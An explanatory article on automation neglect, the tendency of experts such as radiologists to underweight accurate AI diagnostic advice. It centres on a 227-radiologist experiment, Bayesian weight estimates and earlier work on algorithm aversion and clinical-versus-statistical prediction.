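# Automation neglect: when medical experts underweight accurate AI advice

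## What automation neglect is and where the idea comes from

Automation neglect is the tendency to give an automated system's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. It matters most for experts who work with artificial intelligence (AI), particularly doctors, because some diagnostic programs are now at least as accurate as many of the doctors who consult them. A doctor who dismisses good advice may miss a disease that the program identified.

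Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who diagnoses from X-rays and other scans, is checking a chest X-ray for an airspace opacity, a pale patch where the air-filled lung should look dark. She puts the chance of an opacity at 20%. An AI program with a better record than most radiologists puts it at 85%. She raises her estimate to 35% and recommends no follow-up. A panel of chest specialists judges that the opacity is there, so she was wrong even though she took the advice into account and moved her estimate in the right direction.

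The numbers in that case are illustrative, but the setting comes from a real study. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays and had them answer on a slider labeled from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". (The radiologist above would have gone from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".) The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their answers 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average.

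### Neglect, bias and reliance

A small move towards the AI's estimate doesn't prove neglect. The radiologist may have information that the program lacks, such as a patient history that makes an opacity unlikely, and then 35% could be a sensible answer. The definition therefore needs a benchmark, which for Agarwal and colleagues is an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence by the rules of probability. A person shows automation neglect if she gives the AI's information less weight, relative to her own, than this reasoner would, and automation bias if she gives it more. Older writing uses "automation bias" more loosely, to mean following a machine's wrong advice.

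Two other terms describe errors in single cases. Underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice, and overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure these errors and distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor can trust a program and still overrule it. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, so the terms came to medicine from studies that mostly did not involve experts.

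Overreliance and underreliance are judged in hindsight, by whether the advice turned out to be right, while automation bias and automation neglect concern how someone uses the evidence she has at the time. Suppose an AI is right in nine cases out of ten, and a doctor cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. Her best policy is to accept the advice every time. She will then overrely on the AI in one case out of ten, even though she weighs its advice correctly.

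### The forms of advice, and how researchers score a diagnosis

AI advice reaches doctors in several forms, and the form limits what researchers can measure. A probability, such as "85% chance of opacity", is the most convenient, because the doctor can also answer with a probability and the researcher can see how far her estimate moved. Other programs flag part of an image, for example by drawing a box around a suspicious spot on a mammogram. The doctor can accept or dismiss the flag. The absence of a flag is also advice, but it is easy to overlook. Language models can list possible diagnoses with reasons for each. A doctor may use only the third diagnosis on the list, or accept a reason but reject the diagnosis it supported, so no single number captures how much weight she gave the whole list.

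Researchers judge whether an assessment was right by comparing it with a reference answer, called the diagnostic standard. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists for the probability of a finding in each case and counted it as present if their average was above 50%. Answers of 80, 70, 60, 40 and 30% average 56%, so that finding would count as present even though two of the five thought it unlikely. The standard is an expert consensus and can be mistaken. Most chest findings have no definitive test, and where one does exist, patients tend to get it only if a radiologist already suspects something.

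Two scores measure a reader's accuracy against the standard. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears. Suppose 20 of 100 scans show disease. A radiologist who flags 16 of those 20 has a sensitivity of 80%, and if she clears 72 of the 80 healthy scans, her specificity is 90%. She can raise her sensitivity by flagging more scans, but this usually lowers her specificity, which makes it hard to compare a reader who flags many scans with one who flags few.

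The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem by measuring only how well a reader ranks cases. It is the chance that the reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a reader gives two diseased patients 70% and 30%, and two healthy patients 40% and 10%. She ranks three of the four diseased-healthy pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. The AI in the radiology experiment had an AUC of 0.85. A reader who halved all her probabilities would keep the same AUC, because the order of the cases would not change.

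Many studies of language models use vignettes, written patient cases that stand in for live patients. A short one might describe a 30-year-old man with two days of sharp chest pain that eases when he leans forward, give his temperature and heart tracing, and end with a request for the three most likely diagnoses. Every doctor gets the same facts, which makes the comparison fair. But vignettes leave out a good part of a doctor's work at the bedside, which is asking the right questions and writing down the answers.

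### Three things people call "discounting the AI"

Writers on this subject say that doctors "discount" or "ignore" AI in at least three situations, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In one sense, automation neglect means giving an AI's advice too little weight in a probability judgement. Suppose a radiologist raises her estimate that a finding is present from 20% to 35% after seeing the AI's advice, when an ideal reasoner with her information would have raised it to 70%. She has underweighted the advice. This error doesn't always change what happens to the patient. If she had moved from 45% to 55% when she should have reached 80%, she would have underweighted the advice but still called the finding correctly.

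Another is refusing to switch to a correct answer. The doctor keeps her own diagnosis when the AI names a different one that is correct. Researchers can count how often this happens in experiments that record her answer before and after the advice. A refusal alone does not show that she weighed the advice badly, since she may have had good reasons for an answer that turned out to be wrong.

The last is a team score below the AI's own score, meaning that doctors using the AI do worse than the AI alone on the same cases. This can happen even when doctors neither underweight the AI's advice nor refuse to switch, so the gap doesn't by itself show that they dismissed good advice.

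The doctors may never have seen the correct diagnosis, in which case they could not have rejected it. A language model tested alone usually gets the whole vignette and a researcher's carefully written instructions. A doctor who types a short question about one symptom may get a worse answer from the same model.

Double counting is a less obvious way to misuse AI advice. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a faint shadow on the scan leads a radiologist to put this patient's chance at 40%. The AI's output is also 40%. If the AI had drawn on separate evidence, the two findings together would justify about 80%. If its figure came from the same shadow, she should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the AI's output as independent evidence raises her estimate to 80% and diagnoses a disease that is probably absent. She gave the AI's evidence as much weight as her own, yet her final estimate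 is less accurate than either original one. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect and show that it can make AI assistance harmful, whereas underweighting alone can only reduce the benefit.

### Formulas against clinicians

The suspicion that experts underuse good mechanical advice is older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that compared clinicians' predictions about people, based on judgement of the whole case, with predictions from a formula or table that combines a few recorded facts. Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for including them were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to passages copied in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl was cautious about generalising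 this result, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

Later reviews covered many more studies and reached the same result. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gathered 136 studies, including some on medical diagnosis. The formula was more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinician was more accurate in 8. Grove and Meehl counted a difference only when it was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the clinician had all the information the formula used and more, which gave the clinician an advantage.

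How far this applies in a hospital depends on the task. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that researchers judge the predictions only on average. That description fits deciding whether an X-ray shows one particular finding well, but it fits diagnosing a patient who has just arrived much less well, because there are hundreds of possible causes and most of the questions have yet to be asked.

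Clinicians can neglect a formula's answer only if they see it, so a formula that beats them does not by itself establish neglect. A study by Melton, described in Meehl's book, comes closer. Fourteen counselors interviewed 543 new college students and predicted their first-year grades. An equation made the same predictions from an aptitude test score and high school rank. Eleven counselors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three beat it by margins too small to count. Counselors who knew the equation's prediction beforehand still tended to do worse than the equation, though the difference was of borderline significance. Yet in Pollock's extract, the weaker counselors predicted as well as the good ones once they could use the table. The advice helped, but counselors lost some of its accuracy by adjusting it.

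### Advice from people and advice from algorithms

Psychologists who study advice-taking found a similar habit with no machine involved. In their standard experiment a person gives an answer, sees somebody else's, and answers again. The measure is the weight of advice, sometimes "weight on advice":

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

A woman guessing a man's weight from a photograph might first guess 143 pounds, receive advice of 163, and settle on 149. She moved 6 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the advice, so she gave the advice a weight of 30%. The man weighs 164 pounds, so her final guess is off by 15. If she had averaged her first guess and the advice, she would have answered 153 and been off by 11.

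The photograph, the advice and the true weight come from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. They note that a person advised by one randomly chosen peer should generally move halfway toward the peer's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 50%, but that people usually give it only 30–35%. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this underweighting egocentric discounting. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people’s advice*, found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. This need not be a mistake, since someone who knows more than her adviser should move less, but it becomes one when the adviser is more accurate.

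Research on algorithms found that seeing an adviser make mistakes also affects whether people rely on it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done in their course. Some participants first watched a statistical model make a run of forecasts and saw the true result after each. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own) would decide a cash bonus. The humans' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and nearly twice as large on a task about airline passengers, yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Those who saw the model and the human side by side were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. Watching the model's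 mistakes reduced confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while watching the human's larger mistakes reduced confidence in the human in only one.

Many readers took this to mean that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues tested that idea by giving people identical advice under different labels. In the photograph task, participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people. The two papers are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

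People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one random person, and others that it came from an algorithm built on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they gave the algorithm more weight but fell much further short of the ideal weight for it.

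Experts behaved differently from lay people when Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, human or algorithmic. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The accuracy result rests on three forecasting questions, and on one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened. Earlier work by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in 1986, which Dietvorst and colleagues cite, also found that people who knew a subject well relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. But the security professionals discounted advice from human forecasters too, so their behaviour looks more like confidence in their own judgement than a dislike of machines.

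## How neglect is measured against an ideal reasoner

The weight of advice, the psychologists' measure, works poorly for probabilities because the correct estimate can lie beyond the advice. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 20%, and an AI working from separate evidence puts it at 30%. Both sets of evidence make the disease more likely than usual, and together they justify an estimate of about 49%. A radiologist who moved to 30% would have a weight of advice of 100%, even though her estimate would still be too low.

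To compare doctors with an ideal reasoner, Agarwal and colleagues need a scale on which they can add up separate pieces of evidence, and they can't do this with percentages.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and log-odds

The odds of a disease are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 (20 ÷ 80), 50% to odds of 1, and 80% to odds of 4. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief, becomes a single multiplication when it is written in odds:

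*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the disease is present, divided by its probability if the disease is absent. If an AI flags 60% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimated probability of disease. Evidence with a ratio below 1 should lower it.

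Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it (−1.39 at 20%) and positive above it (+1.39 at 80%). Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 adds 1.79 to the log-odds, whatever the reasoner's starting probability.

In percentages, by contrast, the same evidence produces moves of very different sizes. A likelihood ratio of 6 takes a reasoner from 50% to 86%, but from 1% only to 6%. A radiologist who barely moves from 1% may therefore be giving the AI's evidence its full weight. The log-odds scale breaks down at 0% and 100%, where log-odds are infinite and no evidence could shift the answer. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues treat every answer below 5% as 5% and every answer above 95% as 95%.

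### Two weights, b and d

The equation they use comes from the economist David Grether, who wanted to know whether people follow Bayes' rule. In *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (1980), he tested the psychologists' view that people ignore base rates when they revise their beliefs. That view held for participants who were inexperienced or had no money at stake, and less clearly for the rest. In *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic* (1992), he had people infer the contents of bingo cages. Suppose one cage holds four red balls and two white, another holds two red and four white, and a person sees a red ball drawn without knowing which cage it came from. Drawing red is twice as probable from the first cage as from the second, so the likelihood ratio is 2, and the experimenter knows exactly how much the person should revise their belief.

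For a doctor with an AI, the equation reads:

*log-odds the doctor reports with the AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output + d × log-odds from her own reading*

A doctor's own reading covers the image, the patient's history, how common the disease is, and everything else she knows apart from the AI's output. *b* is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, and *d* is the weight she gives her own reading. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. A doctor shows automation neglect if *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias if *b* is larger.

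These definitions compare the two weights with each other rather than with 1, the full weight. A doctor with *b* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.6 underweights the AI's evidence but still shows automation bias, because she underweights her own evidence even more. If both weights were 0.7, she would show neither automation bias nor automation neglect. She would underweight all evidence equally, and her answers would be too close to 50%.

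Suppose a radiologist estimates from her own reading that the chance of an airspace opacity is 20%, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6. She should order follow-up if the odds of an opacity exceed 0.5, a probability of one in three. That threshold suits a doctor who considers a missed finding twice as bad as a needless follow-up, which is roughly the trade-off Agarwal and colleagues infer from the median radiologist's choices in their experiment. They also estimate the weights *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88 for their radiologists, and the table gives the result for a doctor with those weights (figures rounded).

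| | Ideal reasoner | Doctor with *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of her own reading | −1.39 | −1.22 |
| Contribution of the AI's output | +1.79 | +0.47 |
| Final log-odds | +0.41 | −0.75 |
| Final odds | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| Final probability | 60% | 32% |
| Orders follow-up? | Yes | No |

The doctor moves in the right direction, from 20% to 32%, but stops just short of the threshold, so her patient gets the same care as without the AI. Part of that move comes from the doctor slightly discounting her own evidence (*d* is 0.88), which by itself would take her from 20% to 23%.

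She would have ordered follow-up if the AI's evidence had been somewhat stronger. Starting from 20%, an ideal reasoner orders it whenever the AI's likelihood ratio exceeds 2, while this doctor needs a ratio of about 7.6. Her neglect harms patients only when the ratio falls between those two values, because weaker evidence should not change the decision and stronger evidence changes it even at a quarter of its proper weight.

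### When both look at the same image

The AI's likelihood ratio is harder to work out when the doctor and the AI have examined the same X-ray, because their evidence overlaps. An ideal reasoner asks how much more probable the AI's output is with the disease than without it *among patients who look to her the way this one does*. A doctor who asks this about patients in general commits signal dependence neglect. The two answers can differ so much that one raises the probability of disease and the other lowers it.

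In an invented example, a disease affects 10% of patients. From an image, a radiologist puts one patient's chance of having it at 45%, and the AI's output for the same image is 30%. For someone who knew nothing else about the patient, that output would be cause for concern because it raises the chance from 10% to 30%. In odds, that is a rise from 0.11 to 0.43, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9.

But the radiologist also has her own estimate of 45%. If her percentages are accurate, then of 1,000 patients she would put at 45%, 450 have the disease and 550 do not. Their images look suspicious, and the AI tends to give them high figures too. It gives a figure as low as 30% to 63 of the 450 diseased patients (14%) and 110 of the 550 healthy ones (20%). Among these patients, that output has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which makes it mild evidence *against* the disease. Of the 173 patients who receive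 it, 63 have the disease, so the radiologist should lower her estimate from 45% to 36%.

If she uses the ratio of 3.9 instead, with the same weights (*b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88), her estimate rises to 54%. She was 9 points from the right answer before she saw the AI's output, and now she is 18 points away. She has also moved away from the AI's figure while trying to take it into account. Her mistake is to compare 30% with the average patient, when she should compare it with what the AI usually gives for a scan this suspicious.

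Automation neglect reduces her error here. If she gave full weight to both the AI's evidence and her own (*b* = *d* = 1) and still ignored the overlap, she would end at 76%. So a hospital that persuaded its doctors to trust the AI more, without teaching them that the AI's evidence overlaps with theirs, could make some of their estimates worse.

### When AI help can make a decision worse

On average, an ideal reasoner never does worse with more evidence, because she can give useless evidence no weight. Agarwal and colleagues work out which departures from ideal reasoning preserve that guarantee.

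Under pure neglect, AI advice cannot make a doctor's decisions worse, judged by the evidence rather than in hindsight. She gives her own reading its full weight (*d* = 1) and uses the correct likelihood ratio for the AI's output, but gives that evidence a weight between 0 and 1. On the log-odds scale, she and the ideal reasoner start from the same point and move in the same direction, but she moves less far. If her shorter step crosses the threshold for follow-up, the ideal reasoner's longer step crosses it too, so the ideal reasoner would also make every change that she makes because of the AI. When the AI does not change her decision, she does as well as she would have without it.

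The guarantee fails when the doctor overweights the AI, because her odds can cross the threshold when the ideal reasoner's do not. Suppose she starts at 20% again and the AI's likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The ideal reasoner reaches odds of 0.375, below the threshold of 0.5, and does not order a follow-up. A doctor with *b* = 2 and *d* = 1 treats the ratio as if it were 1.5 squared, or 2.25. She reaches odds of 0.56 and orders a follow-up that the evidence does not justify. Without the AI, she would have decided correctly. This error occurs only when the evidence is moderately strong, because once the ratio exceeds 2, the ideal reasoner also orders a follow-up.

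The guarantee also fails if *d* is anything other than 1, even for a doctor who underweights the AI. Consider a doctor who starts at odds of 0.48, just under the threshold, and sees an AI output with a likelihood ratio of 1, which should change nothing. With *d* = 0.88, seeing the output makes her slightly less sure of her own reading. This alone raises her odds to 0.52, and she orders follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues focus their theory on *d* = 1 because their estimate is close to it. That is a reasonable approximation, but "neglect never harms" is not strictly true of the doctors they studied.

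Ignoring the overlap can do harm whatever the weights are, as long as both are above zero. For a doctor whose only mistake this is, the outcome depends on how the ratio she uses compares with the correct one:

- If one is above 1 and the other below, she moves in the wrong direction, and the AI can only hurt her.
- If both point the same way and hers is weaker, she moves too little, which is as harmless as pure neglect.
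- If both point the same way and hers is stronger, she moves too far. She may end up better or worse off, depending on where she started and where the threshold lies.

The radiologist who went from 45% to 54% moved in the wrong direction. If the threshold for follow-up were one in three, this would not affect her patient's care, since 36%, 45% and 54% all lead to follow-up. If the threshold were 50%, she would have correctly held off before seeing the AI's output, then wrongly ordered follow-up after seeing it.

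These results imply that if doctors do worse with an AI than without it on some recognisable group of cases, underweighting the AI cannot be the whole explanation, at least when *d* is close to 1.

### What the weights leave open

A low *b* shows that a doctor underweights the AI's output, but not why. One doctor may know that the output has a likelihood ratio of 6 but adjust her estimate too little. Another may believe that the ratio is only 1.6 and update perfectly on that belief. Because 6 to the power of 0.26 is about 1.6, both doctors would give the same answer, and the equation would assign both of them *b* = 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly take no position on which is happening. The difference matters for the remedy, because the second doctor needs only accurate information about the program.

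*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 lay people in the US judged from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after an AI recommended an answer. About half the participants learned that the AI was right 76% of the time, and how often it was right for each age group. They updated their judgments in much the same way as those who learned nothing about its accuracy. This does not settle whether mistaken beliefs about the AI are the problem, because the information barely affected what participants believed. Those who received it put the AI's overall accuracy at 68% on average, and the others put it at 67%.

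A more basic difficulty is that nobody can look up the right likelihood ratio for an X-ray, as Grether could for a bingo cage. The doctor who moved from 20% to 32% would have been an ideal reasoner if the AI's output had a ratio of 1.9. More generally, Kovach and colleagues point out that without some restriction on the ratios, Bayes' rule is compatible with any move from one probability to another, as long as neither is 0% or 100%. A finding of neglect therefore depends on how accurately the researcher estimated the ratio for the AI's output.

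Agarwal and colleagues estimate the benchmark with a machine-learning model, using cases that radiologists also read without the AI. An earlier version of their paper used a different type of model and found nearly the same weights, so the choice of model matters less than their assumptions. They assume that the percentages a radiologist gives for all the findings on a patient capture everything in her reading that overlaps with the AI's evidence. But she might notice that the patient was lying at an angle and know that this tends to cause the AI to make errors. Her percentages may not reflect this, and the benchmark would then count her justified caution as neglect.

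The benchmark also depends on whether researchers take the radiologist's percentages at face value. If only 10% of the patients she puts at 20% turn out to have an opacity, then an AI output with a ratio of 6 justifies 40%, not 60%, and her final estimate is much closer to the benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by replacing each radiologist's figures with ones that matched how often the findings were present. The weights became *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64. That is still neglect, but only just, which suggests that much of the gap between 0.26 and 0.88 comes from how doctors use percentages. A model in which doctors ignore the overlap still described their behaviour better than one in which they allow for it.

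Finally, people may not update in the way the equation assumes. On the log-odds scale, the same evidence should shift people by fewer percentage points when they start near 0% or 100% than when they start near the middle. Kovach and colleagues found the reverse. When the AI contradicted them, participants who had been at most 10% sure that someone was over 21 moved by 29 points on average, while those who had been just below 50% moved by 8. A version of Grether's equation captured 42% of the predictable variation in the average answers. A simpler rule, in which people keep their estimate if it already agrees with the recommendation and otherwise move part of the way towards 50%, captured 91%.

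This is limited evidence against using Grether's equation for radiologists, because the participants were lay people and the AI gave them only a verdict ("More likely Over 21"), without a probability. The equation was also the best of three candidates for 38% of participants, more than either of the others. When Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' answers, they saw a similar pattern of large moves from extreme starting points, but they call it only suggestive. Agarwal and colleagues tried a more flexible equation that allowed for curved relationships, and it put the line between ordering follow-up and not in nearly the same place.

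## The experiment with 227 radiologists

The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 come from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues first described it in a 2023 working paper, which they were still revising in August 2026. Most of the participants worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals. Only about 14% were based in the United States, but all 227 routinely diagnosed American patients.

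The radiologists in the experiment seem to have been about as careful as they would be at work. On the two findings in the main analysis, they disagreed with the diagnostic standard in about 19% of cases when they had the patient's history but no AI. The radiologists who originally read the same X-rays at Stanford's hospital disagreed with it just as often.

### Four ways of reading an X-ray

The cases came from 324 past patients in Stanford's hospital system. Participants always saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether participants also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. This made four conditions, from the X-ray alone to the X-ray with both.

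The history consisted of the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes were a single word ("Trauma"), while others described symptoms and named the conditions the doctor was worried about. Such details can change a diagnosis. An opacity on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, whereas blood from a cancer is more likely if the patient has no cough.

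The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients and published in 2019. Participants knew that it uses only the image. For each X-ray, it gives a probability for each of a range of findings. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest).

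Before they started, participants read about the AI's accuracy, watched a video, looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Then, for each patient, they gave a probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They took 2.8 minutes per patient on average.

Radiologists vary widely in skill and are expensive to hire, so a comparison between one group with the AI and another without it would have needed a very large sample. Instead, every participant read some cases with the AI and some without. They did so in one of three arrangements:

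- **No repeats.** 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. This arrangement cannot show how one radiologist's answer about one patient changes when she sees the AI's output.
- **Repeats after a gap.** 33 radiologists from VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group, read 60 patients in all four conditions. They worked in four sessions at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget the earlier readings.
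- **AI second.** 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read the same patients with it. The AI could not influence their first answers, but any benefit from simply looking twice would be mixed up with the effect of the AI.

The two-week gap seems to have worked. Seeing the AI's output moved participants' answers towards it in that session, but not in later ones.

A random subset of the hired radiologists could also win a $120 bonus, with better odds the closer their answers came to the specialists' view. The bonus had no detectable effect on their accuracy, which suggests that lack of effort does not explain the results.

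### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between the probability a radiologist gave and the standard, which is 100% if the finding is present and 0% if it is absent. An answer of 20% is therefore off by 80 points if the finding is present and by 20 points if it is absent. When radiologists saw only the X-ray, their average error was 22.6 points.

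Clinical history reduced this error by 0.9 points, or 4%. The AI's probabilities increased it by 0.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the radiologists clearly noticed the AI's output, because the average distance between their answers and that output fell from about 21 points to 17. They also spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had the AI.

A simple formula that combined the AI's output with a radiologist's unaided answer reached an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the participants. The AI alone reached 0.85, higher than that of 78%. The formula did better than the AI because the radiologists' answers contained information that the AI's output lacked, some of it from the clinical history.

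On average, seeing the AI's predictions had roughly zero effect on radiologists' accuracy, because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability close to zero. When the probability was in the middle of the range, they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Few X-rays received a high probability, so the effect of high predictions is uncertain.

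The researchers also sorted the cases by the radiologist's own unaided answer. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is harder to interpret because each answer is partly luck. A radiologist who was unusually confident and correct on one reading will tend to be a little less so on another, even without the AI, which may explain some of the apparent harm. Sorting by the AI's output avoids this problem, so the losses when that output was in the middle of its range are better evidence that the AI did harm.

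### Estimating the two weights

The researchers estimated the weights from 11,420 pairs of answers by the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues first estimated what an ideal reasoner would have said. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the diagnostic standard from the radiologist's unaided percentages and the AI's percentages. Suppose the specialists judge a finding to be present in 45% of cases where the radiologist's estimate is 20% and the AI's is 60%. The ideal answer in those cases is then 45%. Moving from 20% to 45% multiplies the odds by about 3.3, which is the likelihood ratio of the AI's output for someone who already has the radiologist's information. The model made each prediction for patients who were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised the specialists' answers for them.

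They also needed the ratio a radiologist would use if she ignored the overlap between her evidence and the AI's. To get it, they made the same comparison across all patients, leaving out her own reading.

Finally, the researchers found the values of *b* and *d* that best reproduced the answers radiologists gave with the AI. A radiologist may read the same X-ray slightly differently on different days, so her unaided answer is an imperfect record of what she thought when she later saw the AI's output. This mismatch would distort the estimated weights. To correct for it, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to separate the information in the X-ray from day-to-day noise.

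The researchers compared three models of how radiologists update. A lower misfit score (the J-statistic) in the table means a model describes the answers better.

| Model of the radiologist | Weight on the AI (*b*) | Weight on own reading (*d*) | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allows for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allows for overlap across all the patient's findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

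The model that ignores the overlap fits far better than the other two, and statistical tests reject both of them in its favour. All three models show automation neglect. The weight of 0.53 does not represent twice as much attention to the AI as the weight of 0.26, because the two weights multiply different likelihood ratios, only one of which allows for the overlap.

### Why neglect alone does not explain the result

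Pure neglect cannot explain the losses in the middle of the AI's range, because underweighting advice can reduce its benefit but not make it harmful.

When the AI's output was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it. An ideal reasoner would have given lower probabilities with the AI, as would a radiologist whose only error was underweighting it. Of the models that Agarwal and colleagues compared with these averages, only the one in which radiologists ignore the overlap reproduced the increase.

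A likely reason is that radiologists compared the AI's output with the risk for an average patient. The specialists judged these findings to be present in only about 15% of cases, so an output of 30% looks worrying, even when the scan looks suspicious enough that 30% should be mildly reassuring.

The researchers then grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect the AI's evidence. The table shows how much the AI changed the average error in each group, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean better answers. The last two columns are predictions for an ideal reasoner and for a radiologist who allows for the overlap but underweights the AI.

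| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Actual radiologists | Ideal reasoner | Neglect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the AI's evidence look weaker, or leaves it unchanged | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 |
| Makes the AI's evidence look stronger | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Makes it point the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 |

Averaging the rows, weighted by their share of readings, gives a rough estimate of how much each mistake reduces the benefit of AI advice. An ideal reasoner would have reduced the error by about 7.7 points, and a radiologist whose only mistake was neglect would have reduced it by about 5.4. The actual radiologists increased it by about 0.2. On these figures, neglect alone removes less than a third of the possible benefit, and the rest is lost only when radiologists also ignore the overlap.

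The preferred model, which includes both mistakes, correctly predicts the direction of the change in all three groups but understates its size. In the group where the AI helped, it predicts an improvement of 1.8 points, but the observed improvement was 9.5. Some of this difference may again be due to chance, because the grouping depends on the radiologist's unaided answer. The averages across all the readings are less affected by this problem.

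When the AI's output was close to zero, radiologists lowered their estimates on average and became more accurate. This rules out a simpler explanation for the rise in the middle range, that radiologists fear being sued for a missed finding and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them.

### Which radiologists benefited

The AI made 48% of the radiologists more accurate, roughly as expected if the average effect is zero and individuals vary around it. A hospital would want to identify these radiologists in advance so that it could give the AI only to them.

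Nobody has found an easy way to predict which radiologists will benefit from AI advice. Yu and colleagues (2024), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, looked for predictors in data from the same experiment. Years of experience, specialising in chest scans and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. A radiologist's accuracy without the AI did not reliably predict this either.

Yu and colleagues found no clear relationship between radiologists' skill and their benefit from the AI when they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. This is surprising, because weaker readers would seem to have the most to gain. They do appear to gain more if both are measured on the same patients, but this is partly due to luck. Radiologists who do badly on a set of cases are partly unlucky, and they will probably do better on the same cases next time whatever help they get.

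The AI's accuracy on each case mattered more. When its output was within 20 points of the specialists' view, radiologists improved slightly. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by about 17 points. So radiologists could still be badly misled by the AI, even though they gave it too little weight on average.

However, a 2026 study by Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from the AI.

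### How well the findings hold up

The diagnostic standard is the most obvious thing to question because it is the opinion of five people. Agarwal and colleagues tried replacing it with the average view of the other participants. The two standards agree in about 89% of cases, but the AI is more accurate than 78% of participants under the original standard and only 43–48% under the replacement.

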